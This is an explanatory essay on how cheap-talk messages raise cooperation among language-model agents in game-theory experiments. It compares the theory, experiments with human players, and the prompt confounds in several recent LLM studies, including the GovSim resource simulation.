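# What causes the rise in cooperation when language-model agents exchange cheap-talk messages

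## Cheap talk, the games and the claim being tested

In game theory, cheap talk means messages that bind no one and leave a game's payoffs unchanged. A player who says "I will cooperate" and then does the opposite faces no penalty. Economists have studied such messages since the 1980s, in theory and in laboratory experiments. More recently, researchers have had large language models play the same games, and many report that the models cooperate more when they can write to each other before they move.

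It is less clear why cooperation rises when language models exchange messages. Models that exchange messages also get longer instructions, write more text and read more text before choosing a move. Any of these differences could change a model's move, even if the messages tell it nothing about the other player.

Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, characterised cheap talk as costless, non-binding and non-verifiable communication. Such talk has no direct effect on payoffs, but it affects them indirectly through listeners' responses. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, called the view that sensible players would ignore it a verbal confusion. If a lie leads the listener into a mistake that also hurts the speaker, even a selfish speaker has a reason to tell the truth. How much messages can achieve therefore depends on the game.

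### Three games

In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) built two standard games from the same four payoff values. In both games, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, and each player's payoff depends on both choices.

| Your move | Other player's move | Your payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma | Your payoff in the Stag Hunt |
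|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 5 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 5 | 3 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 0 |

The games differ only in which outcome earns 5 and which earns 3, but this changes the problem the players face. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player earns more by defecting whatever the other player does, getting 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. If both players defect for this reason, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

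The Stag Hunt takes its name from a story about hunters who can bring down a stag together or catch a hare alone. Hunting stag is the cooperative move. Each player's best move is to match the other, so the game has two Nash equilibria, meaning outcomes in which neither player could gain by changing only their own move. Both players prefer the stag equilibrium, but a lone stag hunter earns nothing. If p is the probability that the other player hunts stag, stag earns 5p on average and hare earns 3p + (1 − p), so stag is better when p exceeds one third.

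That threshold depends heavily on the payoffs. In Farrell and Rabin's example, two stag hunters get 9 each, a hare hunter gets 8 or 7 depending on the other's choice, and a player needs to be more than 87.5% sure that the other will hunt stag before stag is the better choice. In larger groups, a player also needs more confidence in each of the others. In the four-player version in *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026), everyone gets 10 if all four hunt stag, a hare hunter always gets 3, and a stag hunter gets 0 if anyone defects. Stag is the better choice only if the chance that all three others hunt stag is above 30%. If they choose independently and are equally likely to hunt stag, each has to be about 67% likely to do so.

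The public goods game carries the conflict of the Prisoner's Dilemma over to a group. Each of N players starts with e points and puts some amount c into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by r and divides it equally, so player i ends up with

payoff of i = e − cᵢ + (r/N) × (sum of all contributions).

With four players, 10 points each and r = 2, every point a player contributes returns only half a point to that player, so each player always does better by keeping it. But if all four contribute everything, each finishes with 20 points, compared with 10 if nobody contributes. A single free-rider among three full contributors gets 25 and leaves them with 15 each. This conflict exists whenever r lies between 1 and N, and it weakens as r grows. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) reports ten-round games at r = 1.1, 2.0 and 2.9, in which cooperation by three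 models, all now well behind the best current models, generally rose with r.

### What theory predicts

Farrell and Rabin judge a statement of intent by two tests. A message is self-signaling if the speaker wants to send it if and only if it is true. It is self-committing if the speaker has a reason to carry it out once the listener believes it.

In a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once, the message "I will cooperate" should not change what either player does. The sender wants the receiver to cooperate whatever she plans to do herself, so the message reveals nothing about her plans. She earns more by defecting even if he believes her, and he earns more by defecting even if he is certain that she means it. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, ran this game with students in Barcelona and found something close to the predicted result. Senders announced cooperation 79% of the time,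 but only 10% of all moves were cooperative. Farrell and Rabin caution, however, that other studies suggest people playing for moderate stakes often behave as if they wanted to cooperate provided the other player does, which turns the dilemma into a coordination problem. A rise in cooperation after messages is therefore evidence against purely selfish play, but it does not by itself show that something other than the messages contributed.

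Theorists disagree about whether cheap talk leads players to the better equilibrium in the Stag Hunt. Farrell argued in 1988 that one player's announcement should be enough, because "I will hunt stag" is self-committing, meaning that a speaker who expects to be believed does best by hunting stag. Robert Aumann objected in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that the speaker would say the same thing while planning to hunt hare. With the payoffs in the table, a hare hunter gets 3 if the other player hunts stag and 1 otherwise. The speaker therefore gains if the listener hunts stag, whatever she plans to do herself, so he learns nothing from her announcement. Farrell conceded the point for a player who chooses a move before a message, but thought the matter unclear when the message comes first. Farrell and Rabin later accepted the force of the objection but still suspected that talk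 would help a good deal.

Aumann's argument applies only when a hare hunter strictly prefers that the other player hunt stag. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, had people play two nearly identical games. In the first, the safe move paid the same whatever the other player did. In the second, it paid more if the other player made the risky, cooperative move. After both players had announced the cooperative move, more than 96% of choices were cooperative in the first game and fewer than half in the second. Charness let only one player send a message and found high coordination even in games where Aumann's argument applies. So the argument identifies a real weakness in such promises, but they can still help players coordinate. It applies to the Stag Hunt of Lorè and colleagues but not to the one in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, where hare always pays 3, so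 results from the two games are not interchangeable.

*When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, by Ellingsen and Östling, offers one explanation of how a promise can help even if the speaker would make it anyway. In its model, players doubt that their opponent has thought the game through. The simplest type chooses at random, the next expects a random opponent, and each further type expects an opponent one step below it. The model also assumes that players tell the truth when lying gains them nothing. In Farrell and Rabin's version of the game, someone who expects a random opponent earns 4.5 on average from stag and 7.5 from hare, and so picks hare. If that player hears the opponent announce stag and believes it, stag becomes the better choice. A more sophisticated sender foresees this response, so they announce stag and hunt it. Messages help more when both players gain from the better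 equilibrium. In *Communication in stag hunt games*, Agranov (2024) found that a message from one player raised efficient coordination from 20% to 90% of pairs when both gained, but only from 2% to 27% when just one did.

Even so, the receiver may ignore the messages. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed a sender who knows something that a receiver needs in order to act, and showed that messages can carry more information as the two parties' interests become more closely aligned. Their model also always has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the receiver responds to every message with the same action (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2017, *Strategic Information Transmission*). If the receiver ignores all messages, the sender has no reason to make them informative, and the receiver loses nothing by ignoring uninformative messages. The same logic holds in any game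 with cheap talk. Farrell and Rabin considered babbling absurd between people who share a language and have no reason to deceive each other, but equilibrium analysis alone cannot rule it out. Theory is therefore consistent with cheap talk having no effect in a Stag Hunt or a very large one.

The prediction that talk changes nothing applies to the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, but many experiments with language models use repeated games whose end the agents do not know. Suppose that after every round another follows with probability δ, and that both players plan to cooperate until someone defects, then defect for good. Following the plan earns 3 per round, for an expected total of 3/(1 − δ). Defecting now earns 5 once and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when δ is one half or more. A proposal to follow the plan is then self-committing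 but not self-signaling, like a promise to hunt stag.

### How an experiment with language models runs

A language model continues a text, called the prompt, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. An agent in these experiments is usually a language model with instructions that assign it a role in the game. The model has a record of earlier rounds only because the experimenter's program writes them into its prompt.

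The study by Lorè and colleagues follows the usual sequence. A system prompt describes the situation, the payoffs and the two available moves, which are neutrally labelled A and B. In the communication condition, the program then calls the model once for each agent to get a message. It shows each agent the other's message only after both have written, so neither can reply to the other. It then asks each agent for a single letter, extracts the move from the response (called parsing), computes the payoffs, adds the result to both histories and starts the next round. A match, meaning one complete game between a fixed pair or group, lasts ten rounds here. In the no-message condition, the program skips the messages and asks only for moves.

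Models do not always answer in the required form, so a study needs a rule for handling unusable replies. Lorè and colleagues left out 39 of 19,200 matches for this reason, too few to affect their conclusions.

Identical prompts can also lead to different moves, because the program usually samples from the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next tokens. A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the likelier tokens. The model gives each token a score, and the program divides the scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. If A scores one unit above B and no other token is in play, the program picks A 73% of the time at temperature 1 and 78% at 0.8, the value in this study. As the temperature approaches 0, it picks A every time. Researchers therefore run many matches per condition. The independent unit is the match rather than each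 of its ten rounds, because an early defection appears in every later prompt and may influence later moves.

### The claim and its rivals

The usual result is a difference between two averages:

effect of communication = cooperation with a communication phase − cooperation without one.

"Cooperation" here can mean the cooperation rate, the share of individual moves that are cooperative, or the group cooperation rate, the share of rounds in which every player cooperates. If four players each cooperate independently 90% of the time, the group cooperation rate is only about 66%. The reported increases can be large. Lorè and colleagues measured a rise in the cooperation rate from 58.6% to 82.1% in the Prisoner's Dilemma, averaged over four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) reports one from 0% to 96.7% in a four-player Stag Hunt with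 one-word messages.

If the experimenter runs both conditions with otherwise equal settings and enough matches, the difference in cooperation between them is a sound estimate of the effect of adding the whole communication phase. This comparison doesn't justify crediting the messages with the whole effect, because the phase also introduces several confounds, which are other changes that come with the messages and could raise cooperation themselves. Comparing the phase with silence can't separate these possible causes.

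In cheap-talk theory, messages raise cooperation through their content. An agent reads that its partner intends to cooperate, revises its expectation and acts on it. If this accounts for the rise, cooperation should fall back when unrelated text replaces the message.

Extra reasoning is a rival explanation for the rise in cooperation because a model that has to write a message produces text about the game before it moves, and that text can be in its prompt when it chooses. Writing "let's both pick A" may steer the model toward A even if nobody receives the message. If this explanation is right, cooperation should still rise when agents write messages that the program never delivers.

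The instructions may use cooperative wording. The prompt in *Byzantine Cheap Talk* tells each agent to maximise its own score, but also to send a message that will help it "coordinate with others". This wording alone may lead a model to cooperate, in which case the same phrase should raise cooperation even when agents exchange no messages.

Social context may also raise cooperation. A line attributing a text to another player is another cue that the model has a counterpart, and it may trigger patterns learned from the many human conversations in the training data. Naming a sender could then affect cooperation even when the message has no bearing on the game.

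Researchers try to separate such explanations by ablation, which means removing or replacing one ingredient, keeping everything else fixed, and measuring how much of the effect remains. Suppose agents cooperate 40% of the time without messages, 80% with messages, and 60% when the program replaces every message with a remark about the weather. Half of the 40-point rise then remains without the original content. The content may contribute more or less than 20 points in other conditions, because ingredients can depend on each other. For example, a promise may raise cooperation a lot when it comes from the partner but not at all when it has no named author. The separate contributions then need not add up to the total.

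## How experiments with people separated messages from their side effects

Psychologists faced the same problem with human players in the 1970s. People cooperate much more in social dilemmas, games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and the public goods game, if they can talk first. *The Sources of the Communication Gap* (He, Offerman and van de Ven, 2015) puts the average gain from meeting and talking at 40 percentage points, citing meta-analyses (pooled analyses of many experiments) by Sally and by Balliet. According to the review *Exploring individual and organizational factors influencing cooperation in commons*, Balliet also found that communication had a stronger effect in large groups than in small ones, and when people spoke rather than wrote. The 40-point figure is therefore a poor benchmark for language models, which exchange written messages and often play in pairs.

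People who talk before a game also get acquainted, think about the problem, hear moral arguments and make promises. Over the following decades, researchers ran experiments that removed one or two of these at a time.

### Talking about something else

Dawes, McTavish and Shaklee (1977), in *Behavior, communication, and assumptions about other people's behavior*, had groups of eight play a social dilemma once, for real money. A cooperator earned $2.50 and a defector $12, but each defection cost every member of the group $1.50, and nobody could end below zero. If all eight cooperated, each got $2.50, and if all defected, nobody got anything. A lone defector got $10.50 and the seven others $1 each.

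*Social Dilemmas* (Dawes, 1980) gives cooperation rates for groups under four conditions. The rate was 30% in groups that could not communicate and 32% in groups that spent ten minutes estimating what share of people in Eugene, Oregon, fell into various income brackets. It was 72% in groups that discussed the dilemma but could not ask for commitments, and 71% in groups where each member also had to announce a choice after the discussion.

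The discussion of incomes differed from the relevant discussion only in its subject, since people still met, heard each other and talked for ten minutes. It raised cooperation by only two percentage points, so brief acquaintance seems to have contributed almost nothing. The figures that He and colleagues quote from the original study are slightly different, 27% and 35%, but that gap is also small compared with the gain from relevant discussion. Experiments with language models can apply the same idea by replacing an agent's message with unrelated text.

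The announcements are harder to interpret. Every participant promised to cooperate, which, as Dawes remarks, is the only reasonable thing to announce whatever one intends. Because everyone had to make this promise and did, it did not help listeners tell cooperators from defectors. The result is therefore weak evidence about promises that people volunteer.

Several later experiments also found that irrelevant conversation has little effect; He and colleagues list four, published between 1996 and 2014. *Encouraging cooperation* is an exception. Its participants had an unrelated discussion before a Prisoner's Dilemma, and cooperation rose when that discussion involved a coordination task with real consequences, apparently because the task had primed cooperative norms. A replacement topic unrelated to the game can therefore still produce part of the effect, which makes estimating incomes in Eugene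 a safer choice than solving a joint problem.

Banning all talk of the game stops people from making promises, but it also stops them from discussing fairness, working out the payoffs together or saying anything that would reveal what sort of player they are. The 40-point gap between relevant and irrelevant discussion includes whatever effect each of these has.

### Seeing the other player

In *The sound of silence in prisoner's dilemma and dictator games*, Bohnet and Frey (1999) had students look at each other in silence before choosing. This increased solidarity in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in the dictator game, where one player divides a sum and the other has no say. Some of the usual effect of communication may therefore come from knowing who the other person is.

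He and colleagues suspected another cause, concern for reputation. In Bohnet and Frey's experiment, students who had seen each other might meet again in class, whereas partners in the anonymous condition never found out who the other was. At the University of Amsterdam, He and colleagues therefore let every pair meet and varied what happened before the choice. Their one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma paid €8 each for mutual cooperation and €4 each for mutual defection. If only one player defected, the defector got €12 and the cooperator got nothing.

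| Condition | Before choosing | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No meeting; the pair meets in silence afterwards | 21% |
| Silent | Ten seconds face to face, no communication | 24% |
| Restricted | Two minutes of talk, no promises | 43% |
| Unrestricted | Two minutes of free talk | 77% |

In the baseline, players already knew that they would meet their partner, so concern for reputation was the same as in the silent condition. Seeing the partner first raised cooperation by only three points, which is well within what chance could produce. He and colleagues conclude that reputation probably explains the earlier result, though they allow that some of the Zurich students may have been friends.

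The silent condition was hard to enforce. Some participants crossed their hands to form an X, the label of the cooperative move, and three pairs swapped identity cards as a pledge. In their main analysis, He and colleagues dropped these pairs. Including all excluded pairs raises cooperation in the silent condition from 24% to 33%, so a control that let a few signals through would have made silent identification look more effective.

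### Belonging to a group

Discussion might also work by turning strangers into a group whose members care about each other's payoffs. Researchers can test this without any conversation by giving people arbitrary labels. In a Stag Hunt experiment described in *Cooperation and Shared Beliefs about Trust in the Assurance Game*, people cooperated more often when they knew their partner belonged to the same group, even if the groups were based only on heads or tails. *Encouraging cooperation* found that minimal labels also create solidarity in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but that the effect is relatively weak.

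In a 1988 study, Orbell, van de Kragt and Dawes tested whether group identity or promises explained cooperation in groups that discussed a dilemma. Promises were associated with higher cooperation only in groups where every member had promised. In other groups, people who had promised were no more likely to cooperate than people who had not. This counts against the idea that a promise binds the individual who makes it. Unanimous promising may create a sense of belonging, but it may also reflect one that already existed, because the groups themselves decided whether to promise.

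In the 1977 experiment, cooperation barely changed after ten minutes of irrelevant discussion. This counts against a simple version of the group explanation, because that much shared conversation should have created some group feeling. The result is consistent with a version in which only talk about the common problem makes people feel like a group, but that version is much harder to distinguish from an effect of what people say.

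### What a promise adds

The Amsterdam experiment tested promises more cleanly. In one condition, participants could talk about anything, including the game, but could not make any statement that their choice in the game could turn into a lie, such as "I will choose X." Cooperation still rose from 24% to 43%, and lifting the ban raised it to 77%.

Promises could explain that further rise in two ways. Speakers may keep their word because they dislike lying, or promises may reassure listeners who are willing to cooperate if their partner does. To separate these effects, He and colleagues asked participants how likely they thought their partner was to cooperate. They estimated how cooperation increased with this belief in the three conditions without promises, then applied the same relation to the more optimistic beliefs of people who had talked freely. This predicted a cooperation rate of 62.4%.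 The actual rate was 14.6 points higher, and they attribute this excess to commitment. They attribute the remaining 41 points, about 74% of the 56-point rise over the baseline, to "type recognition", meaning that people could better judge whether their partner was the cooperative kind.

People judged their partners more accurately after free talk. Their average estimate of the likelihood of cooperation was 37 points higher for partners who cooperated than for partners who defected, while in the silent condition the difference was under two points. The split between commitment and recognition is less certain, because it assumes that beliefs cause choices. He and colleagues acknowledge that someone who has decided to defect may report a low opinion of the partner as an excuse.

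Of the 61 people who made a promise after free talk, 54 cooperated, compared with 3 of the 13 who made none. This difference doesn't establish that promising changes behaviour, because people who already mean to cooperate may be more willing to promise. Ismayilov and Potters tested this in 2014 with a trust game, in which one player decides whether to rely on another, who can then honour or exploit that trust. They varied whether the program delivered a written promise. According to He and colleagues, people tended to keep their promises even when they knew that nobody had received them. But people who had only exchanged irrelevant messages were about as trustworthy, so Ismayilov and Potters concluded that promises come from people who are already trustworthy rather than making people trustworthy.

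Vanberg (2008), in *Why do people keep their promises*, designed an experiment to separate a preference for keeping one's word from guilt about disappointing a listener who, the speaker thinks, now expects a better payoff. Contrary to the earlier view, changes in expected payoffs could not account for the effect of promises. The disagreement was still unresolved in 2019, when *Most People Keep Their Word Rather Than Their Money* described it as unclear whether promises work through the act of promising or as signals of intention.

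Receivers seem to respond more to what a message says than to the fact of getting one. In the trust game of *Perceived legitimacy of normative expectations motivates compliance with social norms*, receiving a message did not by itself make the first player significantly more trusting. When the message contained a promise, the share who chose to trust rose from 35% to 50%, and when it mentioned a fair split, from 41% to 80%. Appeals to mutual advantage had no effect. These comparisons are more informative than those between people who promise and people who don't, because the receivers had no choice over what the senders wrote to them.

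The form of a promise can also matter. *The Sound of Silence* (Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and Papa, 2019) summarises two studies by Charness and Dufwenberg, which found that promises fostered trust when people wrote them in their own words (2006) but not when they were short and pre-written (2010). Both kinds of message state an intention, so the stated intention cannot fully explain the effect of free-form messages. Writing in one's own words takes some effort and gives the reader more to judge the writer by.

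### Fixed messages in the Stag Hunt

Pre-written messages work better in the Stag Hunt, probably because a promise to hunt stag is self-committing. In Agranov's experiment, participants could only choose between two pre-written statements of intent. They played 15 rounds with changing partners, and the analysis covers the last five.

When both players gained from the stag equilibrium and only one of them could write, senders announced stag in 92% of messages, and both players did what the message announced in at least 98% of cases. When only one player stood to gain, senders announced stag less than half the time, and both players still did what the message announced in at least 80% of cases. Both versions had a communication phase with the same rules, but senders proposed stag at different rates, and play largely followed the proposals. Merely having a communication phase would not produce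 this pattern. Because players were randomly re-matched, the receivers' own leanings are also unlikely to explain it.

Pairs did worse when both players could write. With equal gains, 51% of pairs then reached the efficient outcome, compared with 90% when one player wrote. Both players announced stag in 62% of the two-way exchanges, and people hunted stag only after two matching announcements. Most experiments with language models, including the one by Lorè and colleagues, use two-way messages, so human behaviour would not lead one to expect a near-perfect result there.

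Participants in these experiments knew the payoffs from the start, but *Communication increases cooperation among students in a coordination game* (2025) reports a Stag Hunt in which 127 pairs of students had to discover them over 40 online rounds. Joint stag hunting became more frequent over time only in pairs that could communicate. Messages may have helped these pairs learn the payoffs faster by letting them share what they had found, which has little to do with promises. The experiment compares communication only with silence, so it can't show how much of the gain came from shared information and how much from stated intentions.

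### Instructions and private reflection

Changing the instructions can change people's moves as well as language models'. Participants in the 1977 experiment often moralised at each other, warning, for example, that a defector would have to live with it for life. In *On Getting People to Cooperate When Facing a Social Dilemma*, Dawes, Shaklee and Talarowski moved the moralising into the instructions and banned communication. Control groups heard a neutral account of the payoffs, while the other groups heard a long text about whaling, exploitation and the common good, which described one move as cooperating and the other as exploiting the group. Cooperation was 24% with the neutral text and 63% with the moralising one. In a second experiment, with students in Santa Barbara, the rise was smaller, from 54% to 68%.

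So a text from the experimenter, with no message from any other player, increased cooperation almost as much as discussion did. The sermon combined a moral appeal with explanation and pressure to please the experimenter, and the data do not show which of these mattered. It was also 938 words long, and earlier attempts to introduce morality in a sentence or two had failed. This suggests that people are fairly insensitive to small changes in wording, but there is no reason to assume the same of language models.

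*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* tested whether reflection alone was enough. Groups had to contribute enough to avert runaway climate change, and players answered questions about their mood, expectations and hopes. Seeing encouraging answers from others kept cooperative players hopeful as the group fell behind, but merely contemplating the questions did not. Contemplating the questions is the closest human equivalent to having a model write a message that nobody receives, although answering questions about one's mood differs from drafting a proposal to cooperate.

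Other differences have no real human counterpart. An experimenter can let people talk without changing the game's description, but opening a channel for a model always changes the text from which it chooses a move. People who sit in silence can still think about the game, whereas a model told to answer at once with a single letter writes out no reasoning first. When both agents run on the same model with the same instructions, they differ only in their histories and the randomness of sampling. That leaves very little difference in type for them to recognise, although type recognition is what He and colleagues credit with most of the human effect.

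## What else changes in the prompt when agents are allowed to talk

*Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* reported cooperation rising from 0% to 96.7% in a four-player Stag Hunt. The paper prints its prompts in full, so readers can compare line by line what agents read with and without messages.

Without messages, the program calls each model once per round for some reasoning and a move. With messages, it calls each model twice. The first call uses a communication prompt, which asks for reasoning and a single word. Once all four agents have answered, the program puts their words into an action prompt, which asks for more reasoning and a move. The payoffs are the same in both conditions, with 10 points each for a joint stag hunt and 3 for hare.

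### The two prompts that ask for a move

| Part of the prompt | No-message condition | Communication condition (action prompt) |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the game | "Stag Hunt Game" | Not given |
| Objective | Maximise personal score "over all rounds" | Maximise personal score |
| Announced length | 10 rounds | None |
| How agents choose | "secretly and simultaneously" | Not stated |
| Words from this round | None | Four |
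| History | Past moves | Past words and moves |
| What to reason about | The history, "the risk of coordination failure", the reward, the others' likely moves | Whether the others' words signal cooperation, whether they are a trick, the best move |

Both prompts label the stag outcome as best for the group and hare as the safe choice. Those labels may influence every agent, but they can't explain a difference between the conditions.

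The instruction to analyse "the risk of coordination failure" probably lowers cooperation in the no-message condition. A model writes its reasoning before its move, so describing how the other three agents might let it down makes "Hunt Hare" a more likely continuation. The action prompt contains no such instruction. Lower cooperation without messages widens the gap between the conditions, so this instruction could account for part of the reported effect even if the messages had no influence. The phrase "secretly and simultaneously" may also lower cooperation in the no-message condition. It is true of both conditions but appears only in the no-message prompt.

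The announced number of rounds is harder to assess. The no-message prompt gives ten, although the study's list of rules gives three for this game. A known end can undermine cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and in a three-round version in the same study, one model defected in the last round because no future rounds remained. That reasoning doesn't apply to the Stag Hunt, where a player who expects the others to hunt stag does best by joining them, even in the last round. A model could still apply last-round reasoning there by mistake.

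On the other hand, a long game gives a patient player a reason to try stag early. A failed attempt in the first round loses the 3 points that hare would have earned. But if it persuaded the others to hunt stag for the remaining nine rounds, the player would earn 7 points more than hare in each, or 63 in total. Omitting the game's length, and with it the phrase "over all rounds", could therefore lower cooperation in the communication condition.

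The game's missing name probably matters less, because the options "Hunt Stag" and "Hunt Hare" identify the game anyway. A model that recognises the Stag Hunt may recall textbook discussions of it, but these cover both the better equilibrium and the risk of aiming for it.

The action prompt also adds two questions that encourage opposite readings of the messages. The first is whether the words "signal an intent to cooperate". This introduces the idea of cooperation, a word that appears nowhere in the no-message prompt, and encourages a favourable reading of anything friendly. The second, "Is it a trick?", encourages suspicion, which may lead a model to choose hare. That suspicion has little basis in this game, because a hare hunter gains nothing by luring the others into hunting stag.

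The effect of the first question depends on the words beside it. If the program replaced those words with irrelevant ones, the natural answer to the question would be no, and a question that had encouraged cooperation might discourage it. Replacing the words but keeping the question therefore doesn't create a neutral control. The differences in wording don't all favour the communication condition, and reading the prompts isn't enough to work out their net effect.

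### The four displayed words

A list of words gives a model something to reason about besides the payoffs, especially in the first round, when there is no history. The model may then respond to features of the text that are unrelated to the other players' plans. In one example from *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, which uses very similar templates, all the agents had broadcast some form of "stag", but GPT-4o (OpenAI, 2024) took the differences in capitalisation as a possible sign of uncertainty and hunted hare. A model's written reasoning is not a reliable record of what caused its choice, though in this study it contradicted the move in only 29 of 12,600 cases.

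The prompt also names the player who sent each message. In the same study, Mixtral's output mentioned that Agent_2 had said "stag" in the previous round and then hunted hare, so the model could check a new promise against that agent's record. Even without such a record, messages from named players remind a model of the other players more strongly than a statement that four players are taking part.

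Messages also add words to the prompt whose meaning may matter. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* reports that "stag" made up 73% of messages in cooperative rounds, and argues that it worked better than words such as "together" or "cooperate" because it directly names the move. This is plausible, but groups already inclined to hunt stag may also be more inclined to say so, and comparing rounds within the communication condition can't separate these explanations.

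One of the four words is the agent's own. An agent that sees its own "stag" in the list may hunt stag to be consistent with it, even if it ignores the other three.

### Separate and continuous contexts

The communication prompt gives each agent the goal of sending a message that will help it "coordinate with others". The agent must then reason about which word would convince the others to coordinate for its own benefit. Both instructions favour the stag outcome, because it is the only one that gives an agent more than 3 points. An agent that has worked this out might hunt stag whatever the others write.

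In the printed templates, however, this reasoning has hardly any way to influence the move. The action prompt lists the four words and restates the payoffs and the history, but it includes none of the reasoning from the communication call. A program must restate this information if every call starts afresh, so the two calls have separate contexts (the text a model can see when it writes). An agent may write a whole paragraph in favour of stag, but the only part of it that appears in the action prompt is one of the four words.

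With separate contexts, the goal of coordinating can also affect moves only through the broadcast words. It can lead agents to send encouraging words, but the phrase is no longer in the prompt when they choose a move. Replacing all four words with unrelated text would therefore block the influence of the extra reasoning and the stated goal, as well as removing the original content. If cooperation then fell, it would be unclear whether agents had been responding to the other players' words or to their own. To find out, an experimenter would have to replace only the other three words.

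Extra reasoning is also a smaller change in this study than it may seem, because agents in the no-message condition already have to reason step by step before they move. The communication phase adds a second round of deliberation.

Other programs use a continuous context, adding each new prompt and reply to a single conversation. The program of Lorè and colleagues, for example, first sends the system prompt and stores the model's acknowledgement in that agent's private conversation. When an agent that can send messages makes its tenth move, its context contains twenty prompts from the rounds and nineteen replies, ten of them messages it wrote. An agent in the no-message condition has ten prompts and nine replies, which should all be single letters.

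In a continuous context, an agent's own message comes shortly before the request for a move, and replacing the partner's message preserves any influence that writing it had. The same replacement removes this extra deliberation in programs that don't keep a continuous context.

Extra writing may also matter more in this study. Because the action prompt accepts only a letter, the message is the only thing an agent writes about the current round before moving. The prompt's requested limit of 20 tokens leaves little room for reasoning in the message, and Lorè and colleagues excluded models trained to reason at length. By contrast, if the Stag Hunt program kept a continuous context, the agent's whole argument for broadcasting "stag" would still be in its context when it moved. Many leading models of late 2026 reason at length before answering, so whether a program keeps or deletes that reasoning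 could matter much more for them.

### What a shared template leaves in place

Researchers can avoid many of these differences by writing one template and switching a block of it on or off. Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) did this for four two-player games in *When Numbers Start Talking*. Agents read the same payoffs and objective with and without messages. They also knew the length of the game in both conditions, so a difference in behavior can't come from announcing the length in only one of them.

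Besides allowing messages, the optional block tells agents writing in ordinary English to stay in character, treat the scenario as a real situation rather than a game, and be convincing. Since the template also describes each agent as cooperative or selfish, these instructions could strengthen either tendency. The agents also write in turn, so the second can reply to the first.

In *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, Lorè and Heydari (2026) did not tell agents in either condition the name or length of the game. They withheld the name so that models would have to work from the payoffs rather than recall what they had learned about the Prisoner's Dilemma. But only the prompt for agents that could exchange messages included a warning to interpret the other player's statements cautiously.

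The later study by Lorè and colleagues has a similar imbalance. The part of its system prompt that describes a round is more than 250 words long when agents can exchange messages and about 20 when they can't. Much of the longer version should discourage trust. It includes a warning that the other player may not follow through and a ban on disclosing moves or strategy, similar to the ban on promises in the Amsterdam experiment. But it also mentions the other player seven times, while the shorter version never does. If frequent reminders of another player encourage cooperation, part of the measured effect could come from the description of the channel.

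### How early rounds change later prompts

Even with a matched template, the prompts would diverge after the first round. In the Stag Hunt study, the history in the communication condition includes past words as well as past moves. By the third round, an agent's prompt contains eight words from earlier rounds in addition to the four new ones.

The recorded moves also differ. If all four agents hunt stag in the first round, for whatever reason, each learns before the second round that the others cooperated. That record may be enough to keep them hunting stag without any further messages. If one agent hunts hare, the other three get nothing, and the record gives them a reason to switch to hare.

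*Byzantine Cheap Talk* shows that a player's past moves can greatly reduce the effect of its messages. In one condition, a scripted player always broadcast "stag" but hunted hare. The other three hunted stag 98% of the time in the first round but only 43% in the second, when they knew that the scripted player had not done what it said. An average over all rounds therefore combines the effect of the current messages with the effects of earlier success or failure. Two measures avoid this problem: first-round moves, and replay, which re-runs a single decision with an altered prompt and a fixed history.

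A communication phase thus has at least six ingredients that an experimenter can vary separately:

| Ingredient | Form in the Stag Hunt study | How to vary it separately |
|---|---|---|
| Extra call | A request for a word, with its own reasoning | Show each agent only the word it wrote itself |
| Goal wording | The aim to "coordinate with others" | Add the phrase to the no-message prompt |
| Presence of text | Four words shown before the move | Add unrelated words with no named source to the no-message prompt |
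| Attribution | Words presented as coming from the players | Keep the words but remove their source |
| Content | Often "stag" | Replace the words but keep their source |
| Changed history | Past words, and past moves that they may have influenced | Replay one decision with a different history |

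## Whether writing a message works as an extra reasoning step

If the extra-reasoning explanation is right, cooperation should rise even when the program discards every message before delivering it. A model that has to propose something to another player may reason about what would be good for both of them, or it may become committed to a move that matches what it wrote. Private notes should help as much as messages do if the cause is reasoning about the joint outcome, but if the cause is commitment, the text has to state an intention.

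### Taking the discussion out of GovSim

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built GovSim, a simulation in which five agents share a resource that regrows. In its fishing version, a lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents choose privately how much to catch, and the remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. The group can take 50 tons from a full lake, or 10 tons per agent, and the lake will be full again the next month. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses permanently. The other two versions, about sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, use the same arithmetic. A run lasts at most 12 months.

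After each month's catch, a scripted mayor announces what everyone took, and the agents discuss it freely. Each agent then writes down anything it should remember for its own planning, and later prompts include these notes. The communication phase thus adds private writing as well as messages. Agents also reason without the communication phase, because the prompt for choosing a catch includes an instruction to think step by step.

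Piatti and colleagues removed discussion for the four models that had sustained the resource for the full 12 months in more than 10% of runs. Overuse, the share of individual catches above the sustainable level, rose by 22 percentage points, from roughly 24% to 45%. The evidence for an effect on collapse is much weaker. Silent groups lasted about one month less on average and caught slightly less in total, but chance could explain both differences. In the fishery, GPT-4o groups survived all 12 months with or without discussion, even though their overuse rose from under 1% to 32% without it, because a lake can withstand some excessive catches if other agents take less.

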